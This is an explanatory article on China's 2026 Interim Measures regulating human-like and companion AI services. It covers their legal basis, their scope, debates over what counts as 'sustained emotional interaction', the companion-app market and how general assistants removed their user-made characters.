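# China's Interim Measures on Human-like Interactive AI Services (2026)

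## How the measures came about and what kind of law they are

The Interim Measures on the Administration of Human-like Interactive AI Services (the Measures) are a Chinese regulation on AI services that simulate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. They typically cover companion apps, such as Xingye, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao, on which people chat or role-play with AI characters. The 32 articles bar providers from generating certain content, require them to step in when a user is in danger, forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors, restrict the use of chat records, and require providers to report to the regulator on their own safeguards.

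In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Xiamen University legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) call the Measures China's first rule devoted to human-like interactive AI services. New York and California had already passed laws on AI companions in 2025.

### The issuing bodies and the rank of the rule

The five bodies issued the Measures as their Order No. 21, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation of the final text by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. Besides the CAC, the signatories are the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees economic planning; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms and the technology industry; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and investigates online crime; and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles consumer protection, competition and product quality.

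Under Article 4, the CAC coordinates supervision nationally, its local branches do so in their own areas, and the other bodies act within their usual responsibilities. The article also gives a role to the press and publication authorities, which did not sign the order. They may be included because of their experience regulating video games in China, where in 2021 they cut online gaming for under-18s to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

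Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, classes the Measures as a departmental rule (部门规章) in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), a newspaper interview about companion robots. Central government ministries and agencies issue such rules, which rank below statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee and below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Courts reviewing a regulator's decision must apply statutes and State Council regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, so they can disregard one that conflicts with a higher-ranking text.

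A departmental rule also needs some basis in higher law before it can place new duties on companies or citizens, so Article 1 cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online. China has no statute specifically on AI, as the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* when the draft appeared, so regulators have to rely on laws on related subjects. None of the four texts is mainly about adults' emotional dependence on chatbots, and the duties on that point probably have a weaker statutory basis than the duties on data or on children.

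The measures' legal rank also explains the size of their fines. For conduct that no higher law already punishes, a departmental rule can create only warnings, public criticism and modest fines. A 2021 State Council notice capped these fines at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where the conduct endangers life and health and does actual harm. Article 30 sets its maximum fines at these limits. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts the top fine to about 30,000 US dollars, which is very little for a company with millions of users, but the five bodies could not have set a higher fine without a new statute or State Council regulation. If a provider also breaks a higher law, the penalties in that law apply.

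Regulators enforce the measures. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, contrast this with California, where the legislature gave companies more freedom to choose their methods and gave users a right to sue for damages. They were writing about the draft, but the final text also creates no new right to sue.

The word "interim" in the title does not mean that the Measures will lapse on a set date. The 2023 generative AI measures are also called "interim" and are still in force.

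### The earlier AI rules

China has regulated AI one application at a time since 2022, and Latham & Watkins stresses that the Measures supplement the older rules without replacing them. The contents below follow *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a 2026 survey by 解, 任 and 周, three lawyers at the firm Han Kun.

- The provisions on recommendation algorithms (March 2022) cover news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and the like. Providers must let users switch personalisation off, and may not use a customer's habits to charge that customer an unreasonably different price.
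- The provisions on deep synthesis (January 2023) cover AI-made faces, voices, images and virtual characters. Face swaps and cloned voices need a clear label, and a tool that edits someone's face or voice needs that person's separate consent.
- The interim measures on generative AI (August 2023) apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers answer for the lawfulness of their training data and must deal with illegal output. Singer and Sheehan also found a vague call to combat addiction in them, with no details and no enforcement afterwards.
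- The measures on labelling AI-generated content (September 2025) require a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. App stores have to check for both.
- The trial measures on AI ethics review (spring 2026) make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies vet their own AI projects through ethics committees. Outside experts then re-examine three high-risk categories, one of which is human-machine systems with a strong influence on behaviour, mood or health.

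Sources disagree on the date of the ethics measures. Latham & Watkins say they were issued on 20 March 2026, and 解 and colleagues say they took effect in March. Another Han Kun team, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that ten departments published them on 2 April with immediate effect. A document signed on 20 March and published on 2 April would account for the difference. The overlap matters more than the date for companion products. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may well fall into the first high-risk category, though a provider can skip the expert re-examination if an earlier filing or approval already included an ethics check.

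A single companion app can come under nearly all of these rules at once, because it generates text, often speaks in a synthetic voice, and may recommend characters to its users. The older rules mostly regulate individual outputs, the data behind them, or how a platform ranks them. The Measures also cover the relationship that builds up over weeks of conversation, even when no single message is unlawful. In April 2026 the CAC also published a draft on "digital virtual humans", such as AI presenters and virtual idols. 段 and colleagues distinguish the Measures, which deal with how an algorithm interacts with a person, from the digital-human draft, which deals with whose identity the algorithm appears under.

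### Algorithm filing and technical standards

In practice, much depends on two of these older procedures. One is algorithm filing, which the CAC introduced with the 2022 provisions. Within ten working days of launching a service, the company must enter its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report in a CAC database. It then receives a filing number, which it must display. It must also update the entry when the details change and cancel it when the service ends. Formally, filing is a registration, not a licence. It is separate from the filing of generative models under the 2023 measures and from the security assessment, which is a provider's written review of its own safeguards.

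Article 26 applies the filing procedure to human-like interactive services and requires the CAC to check the filed material every year, but it is unclear whether every provider must file. The 2022 duty applies only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that fits a news feed better than a private conversation with an invented character. Latham & Watkins read Article 26 as applying to providers who already have to file under the 2022 provisions, though its wording covers providers without qualification. The provider of a small app has a practical reason to file in either case, because Article 25 requires app stores to check the filings and assessments of the services they list.

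Chinese regulators tend to write a broad duty into a rule and leave the method of compliance to a standard. The standards are the work of TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which Singer and Sheehan describe as the CAC's technical standards group. For example, the 2023 measures required providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but included no test for this. Several months later, TC260 issued a document on how to check training data and model outputs for illegal content. The standard for the 2025 labelling rule was ready in advance, and both took effect on the same day.

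The rules for human-like services again came before their supporting standards. TC260 had called for submissions on an accompanying standard by February 2026, but on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, still listed supporting standards among the next steps (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). At the end of July, Zhang told 法治日报 that companion robots in particular needed more detailed standards and liability rules. Providers therefore had to start complying with terms such as "extreme emotions" and "excessive dependence" before there was an agreed way to measure them.

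### Why the regulators acted

On the day the Measures were issued, a CAC official said that human-like services had grown fast and were finding uses in culture, childcare and companionship for older people, according to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026). The official's concerns were harm to minors, threats to online information security, risks to health and safety, and deeper ethical problems. Emotional dependence is not on that list by name, although several articles of the Measures deal with it directly. Both the official's account and Article 1 include national security among the aims, so the Measures belong to China's long-standing control of online content as much as to consumer protection.

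The concern about minors predates the measures. Singer and Sheehan see the draft as the first time China applied its anti-addiction tools to AI. Those tools include time limits on gaming, a ban on phones during school, and a "minor mode" that mobile internet providers must offer to parents. *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (董, 2026) cites a survey of more than 40,000 pupils by a hospital team in Wenzhou, which found that overuse of AI disrupted normal life for about 13% of them.

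Deaths abroad brought suicide into the discussion. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after spending a long time immersed in conversations with a character on the American service Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, and the parties later settled. People in Chinese policy circles often cite the case, and Singer and Sheehan attribute the wording of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 to this attention. The framework, which a leading Chinese standards body published in September 2025, lists "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" among AI risks. The draft of the Measures followed three months later.

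In China, 董 and 汪 cite state media reports from June 2025 that Zhumengdao had led a ten-year-old girl to cut herself, after which the authorities summoned the operator. 贾 and 龙 also mention press reports that extreme incidents had hastened the rule, though Singer and Sheehan may be right that no Chinese incident had drawn as much publicity as the American ones.

The State Council still wanted the industry to grow while regulators were setting limits on it. 董 and 汪 trace official encouragement to the national AI plan of 2017, which called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. In August 2025, two months after the Zhumengdao reports, the State Council asked for faster development of "companion-type" applications.

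### From draft to final text

The CAC published the draft under its name alone on 27 December 2025. The notice from 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), the CAC's Chinese name, invited comments by email or post until 25 January 2026. The five bodies issued the final text eleven weeks after that deadline, which gave providers about fourteen weeks to prepare. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records the same dates for the draft, the comment deadline, the final text and its entry into force. Some pages mistakenly give the date of entry into force, 15 July, as the date of issue.

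The generative AI measures took a similar path in 2023. The CAC published a strict draft in April, and seven bodies issued the final version in July. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025) describes the result as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The final 2026 measures moved partly in that direction. Unlike the 2026 draft, Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security and combines promoting innovation with governance by law. The 2023 measures use the same formula, as the official questions and answers reproduced in 抚顺市公安局's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* show. Article 6 adds state support for home-grown algorithms and chips.

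The economic ministries that joined between the draft and the final text may have prompted the changes, but the timing alone cannot establish that. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) reports that the final 2023 measures on generative AI dropped the fines in their draft, whereas the 2026 measures added fines that their draft did not have.

The two versions also differ on which services they cover and in their rules on crises, minors, older people and user data. They are easy to mix up because both have 32 articles in four chapters. Article 14, for example, is about the security of user data in the draft and about minors in the final text. An article number cited in a commentary from before April 2026 will often lead to the wrong provision in the final text.

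| Chapter | Articles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose and legal basis, services covered, principles, supervising bodies, industry self-regulation |
| 2. Promotion and regulation of services | 6–25 | State support and public education (6–7); prohibited activities (8); safety management and training data (9–11); registration and crises (12–13); minors (14, 17); older people (15); interaction data (16); AI labels, reminders and exit (18–19); shutdowns and complaints (20–21); security assessments and serious risks (22–24); app stores (25) |
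| 3. Supervision and legal liability | 26–30 | Algorithm filing, yearly review of assessments, a state-backed testing platform, summoning of company heads, penalties |
| 4. Supplementary provisions | 31–32 | Services that touch on health or finance, date of effect |

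## Which services count as sustained emotional interaction

Article 2 determines which services the Measures cover. A provider outside its definition has none of the duties in the Measures, although the older AI rules may still apply.

According to シティユーワ法律事務所's translation of the final text, the measures cover anyone who uses AI to offer the public in mainland China a service of sustained emotional interaction (持续性的情感互动) that simulates a natural person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style. These services include emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, audio, video and similar means. The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, research and similar services, as long as they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

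### What changed from the draft

The definition in the CAC's December 2025 draft was shorter and wider.

| Element | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI technology | Unchanged |
| Audience | The public in mainland China | Unchanged |
| What the provider offers | "Products or services" | "Services" |
| Whom the AI simulates | "Humans" (人类) | "A natural person" (自然人) |
| Duration | No condition | "Sustained" (持续性的) |
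| Emotional content | "Emotional interaction", without examples | The same term, with care, companionship and support as examples |
| Exclusions | None | Five named types of service and similar ones, on one condition |
| Who is a provider | An organisation or individual that uses AI to provide such a service (Article 30) | No definition |

Singer and Sheehan thought the draft's wording could cover nearly every public chatbot, because most imitate the way people talk and will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. They found support in the draft's structure, which set out a broad category of human-like services and placed extra duties on an undefined subset, "emotional companionship services". For example, only services in this subset needed a guardian's consent to serve minors or had to let users leave a conversation easily.

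The final text drops this inner category. Companionship is now part of the definition, and every covered service must offer an easy exit. The five bodies therefore narrowed the range of services but imposed more duties on those still covered.

### The elements of the definition

The Measures do not define "AI technology", but the term is broader than "generative AI", which the 2023 measures use, so a character that runs on older dialogue software could qualify. A person paid to chat with lonely customers does not qualify.

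The words "to the public" probably exclude a wellbeing chatbot that a company runs only for its own staff and a prototype that only researchers can use. The Xiamen University scholars 董 and 汪 would add an explicit exclusion for research and testing that is closed to the public.

A service must also simulate a natural person's personality, thinking and communication style. A navigation app that gives directions in a film star's voice copies at most the communication style. A toy cat that purrs when a child strokes it seems not to be covered, however attached the child becomes, because it imitates an animal. If the toy also talks, remembers the child's secrets and has its own temperament, it is probably covered, since it resembles a cat only in body. 董 and 汪 want AI pets on the list of covered services, which would settle whether such toys count.

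段 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun use the word "sustained" to separate the services the Measures cover from those they don't. They place a single exchange with a customer-service bot outside the Measures and long-term companionship inside. Most real products lie between these two. Zhang Ying, writing in the legal publication Internet Law Review shortly before the Measures took effect, asks whether the word requires daily contact or a stable feeling of relationship (*从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, 2026). The Measures set no minimum frequency, length or depth of interaction. Zhang thinks they did not need to, but points out that the gap gives officials discretion and makes it hard for companies to design around the rule, for instance by deliberately breaking up deep conversations. The two-hour mark in Article 18 only sets when a service already under the Measures must remind users how long they have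 been using it, so it does not help define "sustained".

Memory is one technical clue that a service provides sustained emotional interaction. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 科技日报 that long-term memory and character settings can produce this kind of interaction because they make users feel that they are talking to a real person (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*). Inspectors can check for memory, but it would be a poor sole test because a user may sustain the interaction alone, returning every night to a chatbot that retains nothing from the previous evening.

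董 and 汪 propose four indicators:

- The system holds continuous, many-turn exchanges with the same user, beyond one-off tasks.
- It adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences.
- Its replies extend beyond the task into comfort, companionship or upkeep of the relationship.
- The service mainly exists to build something like a human relationship.

A service need not show all four indicators, but the two scholars do not say how many are enough. The indicators are most useful for ruling out easy cases, such as a bot that answers questions about tax forms.

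### When an interaction is emotional

董 and 汪 mainly criticize the term "emotional interaction", which they find highly abstract and vague. The examples in the second paragraph help somewhat. Zhang infers from them that a service must aim at care, companionship or support. But the word "includes" suggests that the list is not exhaustive, so an AI character that mainly quarrels with its user, or makes the user jealous, could still qualify.

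The most precise proposal for this part of the definition comes from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the standards committee TC260 who often takes part in drafting. Hong's test, which Singer and Sheehan summarise, applies to a dialogue and has three criteria:

1. The AI can recognise emotions, and this capability is switched on at the time.
2. What it recognises affects what the model then produces.
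3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that meets two of the three criteria is an emotional interaction. The third criterion presumably refers to replies that follow a regular pattern of sympathy, such as naming the user's feeling, accepting it and then offering comfort.

Under the two-out-of-three rule, dialogue can in effect count as emotional only if the system uses emotion recognition. Recognition must be switched on to affect the output, so any system that meets the second criterion also meets the first and passes. A system that detects moods but only logs them passes if it also has the empathetic style, but the style alone is not enough, even if the scripted replies are warm.

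A criterion based on recognising emotions is hard to apply to large language models, which usually have no separate component for this. They detect distress in a user's words the same way they detect the topic. If this counts as recognition, almost any modern chatbot meets the criterion as soon as a user sounds upset and the reply takes that into account. If only a dedicated component counts, a companion app could escape the Measures by removing it, which would make the app worse at detecting that a user is suicidal.

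Hong proposed the test while the CAC was still revising the draft, and it does not address duration. Under the final text, it could therefore settle only whether an interaction is emotional, not whether it is sustained. For example, a delivery company's bot that detects a customer's anger and apologises meets the first two criteria, so the exchange is emotional, but a five-minute complaint about a lost parcel is not sustained.

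### The state of the standard

Singer and Sheehan expected TC260's accompanying standard to define when an AI system is engaging in emotional interaction. More than four months after the Measures took effect, providers still seem to have no such standard. On 26 November 2026, Ma Yufei, a postdoctoral researcher at Renmin University's law school, wrote in 法治日报 that the only mandatory national standard relevant to these services was GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content. Separate standards cover emotion-sensing technology, data security and recommendation algorithms, but Ma found no integrated standard for human-like services. TC260 may well be preparing a draft, given its earlier call for submissions, but Ma doesn't mention one.

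TC260 released more general draft guidelines on the ethical security of AI applications in the same month as the Measures. They address developers, service providers and users across all kinds of AI applications, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). Comments were due by 26 April.

Even a finished standard might not settle which services count, because companies adopt recommended standards voluntarily. Ma says Chinese courts usually treat these standards as a guide to how much care a company should have taken, not as duties in themselves. Ma therefore wants mandatory national standards for the terminology, the test methods and what providers must disclose. Until such standards exist, the CAC's local branches and the app stores have to apply Article 2 on its wording alone.

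### What the exclusions exclude

The third paragraph exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research services only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. An education app that keeps up an emotional relationship with its pupils is therefore covered. Sang, writing in 科技日报, comes close to treating the paragraph as a list of exempt products, saying that these services are outside the rule because they do not involve such interaction. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an August 2026 article in 人民日报海外版, the overseas edition of the Communist Party's main newspaper, repeats the condition correctly.

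Read strictly, the paragraph is redundant, because a service without sustained emotional interaction already falls outside the definition. Its purpose is probably practical, since it lets an official or an app store assume that a work assistant is outside the Measures and look for signs of companionship only when there is a reason to.

According to 董 and 汪, the AI companion laws in California and New York also exclude some products. California excludes bots built for a particular function, game characters that keep to the game and avoid high-risk topics, and voice assistants in consumer devices that neither maintain a relationship nor elicit emotional responses. New York excludes customer-service systems, tools for efficiency or research, and software that businesses use only internally. The Chinese list of exclusions doesn't include games or voice assistants. A romance game whose AI characters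 remember the player and talk freely would therefore be judged under the general test, and the Measures might well cover it.

### Hard cases

A smart speaker in an older person's home is outside the Measures if it only reads the weather forecast and gives medicine reminders. If it also asks each morning how its owner slept, remembers the grandchildren's names and chats through the afternoon, it offers companionship and is probably covered. Article 6 supports companionship for older people, but this does not exempt such products. The article treats that companionship as a use of human-like services, which implies that the Measures cover it.

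The second paragraph lists text, images, audio and video "and similar" means, which easily includes a companion robot that speaks. 段 and colleagues advise companies to ask whether a product keeps up an emotional interaction, whether it appears as a recognisable figure, and whether it senses and acts in physical space. A care robot with a lifelike face does all three. It would have to comply with the Measures, the rules on digital humans once they are final, and the standards for humanoid robots, which cover matters such as collisions and emergency stops. The lawyers doubt that a body makes the emotional pull stronger. They think users can project more onto text and voice, because imagination supplies the rest.

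The definition no longer mentions "products", which may matter for toys. A maker is clearly providing a service if its doll connects to the maker's servers for every reply. But if the doll runs a small model on its own chip and never goes online, the maker could argue that it sold a product and does not provide a service. Nothing suggests that the five bodies intended this gap, and a regulator could answer that the doll itself delivers the service.

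A tutor with a personality and a memory is harder to classify. Suppose it notices a pupil's frustration, slows down and offers encouragement. The dialogue is emotional under Hong's test, and over a school year it is certainly sustained. The tutor also meets the first two of 董 and 汪's indicators, continuity and adaptation to the individual, but not the fourth, because its main purpose is teaching. It would be strange for the Measures to treat every patient tutor as a companion. There is a much stronger case for covering a tutor that asks about the pupil's friendships, says it has missed the pupil and keeps talking after the lesson. Zhang imagines a regulator punishing an AI "study companion" whose flattery had made a child emotionally dependent, and expects that the educational label would be no defence.

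贾 and 龙 noted that the draft's wording was not limited to Chinese companies and could cover services provided from abroad to people in China. The final text keeps that wording. A foreign operator that advertises in Chinese and takes Chinese payments is much more clearly offering its service to the mainland public than one that blocks mainland users, even if a few get round the block. Article 2 does not specify where the line falls between these two cases. The Measures also omit the power in the 2023 generative AI measures to have technical action taken against non-compliant services from abroad, though most foreign companion apps would come under that earlier power anyway. A Chinese company's app that is available only overseas is outside the definition.

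The last case is a company that supplies a model for someone else's companion app. 董 and 汪 criticise both versions of the rule for not distinguishing direct providers, which deal with users, from indirect ones, which supply models or programming interfaces. The draft defined "provider", though broadly, but the final text drops the definition. Article 11 still sets rules for providers that pre-train or fine-tune models, which the supplier often does.

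The words "to the public" suggest that the provider is the app's operator, because the supplier's customer is a business. Most of the duties also suggest this, since only the operator can sign up users, contact their families or switch a child to minor mode. On this reading, Article 11 applies to an operator that trains or adapts a model itself. Another reading is possible because the 2023 measures expressly count companies that offer generative AI through a programming interface as providers, and the 2026 Measures neither repeat nor reject this. The CAC's April 2026 draft on digital humans is clearer. 段 and colleagues report that it names four responsible parties: technical supporters, service providers, service users and the platforms that spread the content.

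董 and 汪 would make a supplier's duties depend on what it knows and controls. A supplier of a general model that could not foresee its use in a companion app would owe only general duties, such as lawful training and basic security. A supplier that knew or should have known of the use and set no reasonable limits would be responsible for its own fault. They also want suppliers to ban emotional manipulation in their terms of service, watch for abuse and cut off dangerous apps. This seems fairer than treating both companies alike, though it gives suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers build.

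### Tools that turn into companions

A lonely person who talks to a general chatbot every night may get the same comfort from it as from a companion app. The provider built the chatbot to answer questions, but the user has made it a companion without any change to the product or its description. Zhang calls this "functional drift" (功能漂移) and argues that a rule based on types of service will miss much of the risk. According to Zhang, both products cause harm in the same way, by producing highly empathetic and endlessly agreeable replies that can amplify extreme emotions. A study assistant that someone confides in about self-harm may be more dangerous than a virtual partner that its user rarely opens.

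Zhang's evidence is a February 2026 review of 71 news reports describing 36 mental-health crises linked to chatbots. Some of these crises ended in suicide or admission to a psychiatric hospital. Zhang writes that ChatGPT, a general chatbot, accounted for 71.8% of the known cases. That percentage matches 51 of the 71 reports but no whole number of the 36 cases, so it probably measures how often the press named ChatGPT. ChatGPT also has far more users than any companion app. The review does support the more modest claim that serious harm can follow conversations with a chatbot not marketed as a companion.

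Some evidence from China suggests that people seek comfort from general AI tools. In 2025, a team led by Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces and cities. According to 人民日报海外版, over 60% had used AI, and nearly half of the children turned to AI when something troubled them. The finding covers AI in general, and asking one question about a quarrel with a friend does not amount to a sustained relationship. But at least some of these children probably took their worries to general tools rather than companion apps.

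The wording of Article 2 could cover the nightly conversations, because a question-answering service loses its exclusion once it involves sustained emotional interaction. Zhang nevertheless thinks the Measures depend more on the provider's purpose and the product's main function than on what users do. Companies seem to have read them similarly. The changes announced for 15 July 2026 at the general assistants Doubao and Qwen removed user-made characters but left ordinary chat in place.

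The other articles also deal better with changes by the provider than with changes in how people use a service. Article 22 lists when a company must carry out a security assessment. The list includes adding human-like interactive functions to a service, large user numbers and risks to the public interest, but not a change in users' habits. Only providers that the Measures already cover must notice signs of overreliance or crisis, so a company that regards its chatbot as a question-answering tool has no duty under the Measures to find out whether some users now treat it as a friend.

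The main argument for a narrow scope is that it limits the burden on industry. 段 and colleagues say that the exclusions avoid an industry-wide rule and concentrate supervision where the risk of emotional manipulation is greatest. Without them, a translation tool might have to ask its users for a guardian or emergency contact, as Article 12 requires of human-like services. Even before the final text, Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose such strict duties on every chatbot, because doing so would damage China's competitiveness in AI. These are good reasons to exempt ordinary assistants from most of the duties, but weaker reasons to exempt them from all of them, since a suicidal user needs the same help from either kind of product.

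董 and 汪 want an even narrower rule. They would limit the Measures to services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a sustained emotional relationship, and would list typical cases: AI pets and companions, virtual idols, non-medical emotional counselling, and simulated relatives, teachers or colleagues. They would also exclude task-based services, but they don't discuss the third paragraph, which already excludes many of these. Their version would be easier to apply and would more clearly exclude the lonely user's chatbot, because its main function would still be answering questions, however many people used it for company.

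Other proposals would move away from a single yes-or-no classification. Chen Zihan, also in 法治日报, argues that individually lawful messages can add up to emotional manipulation, so regulators have to look at how a product interacts with people and what it is meant to achieve. Ma would grade services by how strongly they simulate a personality, how far they accommodate the user emotionally, which features keep people coming back and how continuous the interaction is. Higher grades would carry heavier duties, so a general chatbot could have a few duties without having them all.

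Hong's test goes furthest in this direction because it classifies the dialogue rather than the product. The rule could apply to a general assistant during an emotional conversation but not while it corrects a spreadsheet. To know when the rule applies, the provider would have to examine the emotional content of everyone's conversations, including those of people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. Zhang expects regulation to focus increasingly on behaviour and effects, but accepts that this would require near-real-time analysis, with high costs, a risk of misjudgement and a loss of privacy.

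## The companion market and the removal of user-made characters

How far Article 2 reaches into general chatbots is uncertain, but it clearly covers companion apps. Large Chinese technology companies began crowding into this market in 2023, according to 虎嗅's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026). MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer, runs Xingye in China and a sister app, Talkie, abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched Maoxiang in March 2024, and the delivery company Meituan runs Wow. Zhumengdao belongs to a Shanghai company of the same name. There are also many smaller apps, such as Yuni Neko, EVE, MoMood and EchoMe.

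### How a character works

Chinese apps call a character an "agent" (智能体), which is also the word for software that carries out tasks. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute for the information industry, described the second kind to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) as something like a digital employee with tools and permissions. A companion character needs a personality, a history and a memory, but few tools or permissions.

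The user writes or chooses the character's appearance, temperament and background, then shapes its behaviour by talking to it. On Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant, users could also pick a voice or clone their own. Companion apps usually add a plot in which the user plays a part. Users can publish their characters, and *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (北京日报, 2026) found some characters with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of thousands of conversations. On Maoxiang, a character also posts on a social feed, keeps a diary and turns its conversations with the user into a novel.

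A language model by itself retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the app typically stores the character's description and notes from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model receives each time. A user can therefore easily copy the description into another app, but the new character will run on a different model and lack the shared history unless the user can bring that too.

### Users and revenue

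The most detailed figures come from the prospectus that MiniMax prepared for its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong. They combine Xingye and Talkie.

| Xingye and Talkie together | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US dollars) | 0.76 million | 19.46 million | 18.75 million |
| Share of MiniMax's revenue | 21.9% | 63.7% | 35.1% |
| Paying users | 119,700 | 585,500 | 1,390,400 |
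| Average monthly users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| Cumulative users at the end of the period | 10.4 million | 96.1 million | 147.1 million |

The two apps' share fell in 2025 even though their revenue was 39% higher than in the same nine months of 2024, as revenue from MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo AI, rose from zero to 17.5 million dollars. The user figures count devices and accounts, so they overstate the number of people.

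Advertising brought in 11.2 million of the 18.75 million dollars, subscriptions 6.6 million and one-off top-ups just under 1 million. The average paying user spent about 5.40 dollars in nine months. MiniMax earns most of this money when users see or click on advertisements, so it has a financial reason to keep them in the app longer, which is in tension with the Measures' duties on dependence.

MiniMax does not report revenue from its Chinese app, Xingye, separately from that of the foreign one. All its products together earned 14.4 million dollars in mainland China in those nine months, including sales of model access to businesses, so Xingye probably earned much less.

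MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 42.6 million dollars from all consumer products, twice as much as a year earlier, but gives no separate figure for Xingye or Talkie. The company's total revenue for the half-year was 116.6 million dollars, compared with 79 million for all of 2025 in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most of the growth came from businesses and developers who pay to use its models. Companion apps are becoming a smaller part of MiniMax's business, even if their own revenue is still rising.

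Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app sales, ranked Maoxiang first by revenue among generative AI apps on Apple devices in China in the first quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅. Doubao led in downloads and users. Maoxiang had taken in more than $22 million in purchases on Apple devices since its launch, not counting Android sales or advertising. It earned this with 1 to 2 million users in most months and a peak of just over 3 million.

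More than half of Maoxiang's users are women. People born since 2000 are a prominent group, but 43.4% of users are over 35. Users say they most value being remembered, accompanied and understood. They spend an average of 14.8 minutes a day in the app, more than Doubao's users spend in Doubao, according to the technology writer 怪哥 (2026) in *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？*.

A Maoxiang subscription costs 25 yuan a month, and one yuan buys 100 units of "cat food", the app's currency, which is enough for a chapter of a novel. These one-yuan top-ups bring in more than subscriptions. Although each payment is small, one user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. In 2025 the app's monthly users fell while its revenue rose. 虎嗅 attributes this to more advertising and charges after an initial free period, and to users who had put too much time and money into their characters to leave.

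Companion services are still hard to run profitably, because companies must pay for the computing power behind every reply. MiniMax's gross margin on consumer products was only 4.7% in the first nine months of 2025, according to the same prospectus, though that includes costly video generation. Character.AI still had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 怪哥.

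### Companion robots and toys

Hardware is a newer part of the market. On 30 June 2026 the Shenzhen robot maker UBTech launched the U1 series, full-size humanoid robots with lifelike faces and bodies, at prices from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (南方都市报, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). 法治日报 reported that orders for a full-size lifelike robot passed 13,000 before its launch event ended in late June. The newspaper did not name the brand, but the description and date fit the U1.

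At the lowest price, 13,000 robots would cost about 1.56 billion yuan, roughly ten times Maoxiang's total sales on Apple devices. But the figure of 13,000 orders came from UBTech's own announcement on stage, and the company did not expect to ship the first robots until mid-September.

UBTech told 南方都市报 that it treats the Measures as its minimum standard. It sells the robots to adults for "companionship" and says they are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners. This is stricter than the Measures, which forbid virtual partners only for minors. The company may have been thinking of public opinion as much as the law. On 4 July, days after the launch, two industry bodies called on makers of companion robots to guard against ethical risks and protect privacy.

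Toys are much cheaper and have attracted many investors. In *AI陪伴硬件，开始比拼“言外之意”*, 子墨 (2026) counts at least 52 funding rounds for Chinese AI toy companies from 2024 to January 2026, 33 of them in 2025. Most of the funded products talk, but in 2026 several companies released companions that respond mainly with looks, movement and touch. 子墨 attributes this to users' disappointment with stilted conversation and does not mention regulation. Such products, like a toy cat that only purrs, may fall outside the Measures.

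### How the general assistants dropped their characters

Before the summer of 2026, China's largest general assistants also had characters. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, describes how users of Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen could turn a general chatbot into a named tutor, assistant, role-playing partner or companion with a fixed manner of speaking. Both companies supplied some of these characters themselves.

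Tencent acted first, closing the agent feature of its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told users that Doubao's agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. Users could view the related data until 15 October, after which they could no longer see or recover it in the app.

Alibaba sent its notice the next morning and closed the feature in two steps. "Humanlike interactive agents" and the tools that let users make their own agents were to stop on 10 July, and the remaining Qwen agents on 15 July. Qwen's users would lose access to their settings and old conversations at the shutdown. On 15 July, Doubao's agents went offline shortly after 7 p.m. and Qwen's went offline late that night.

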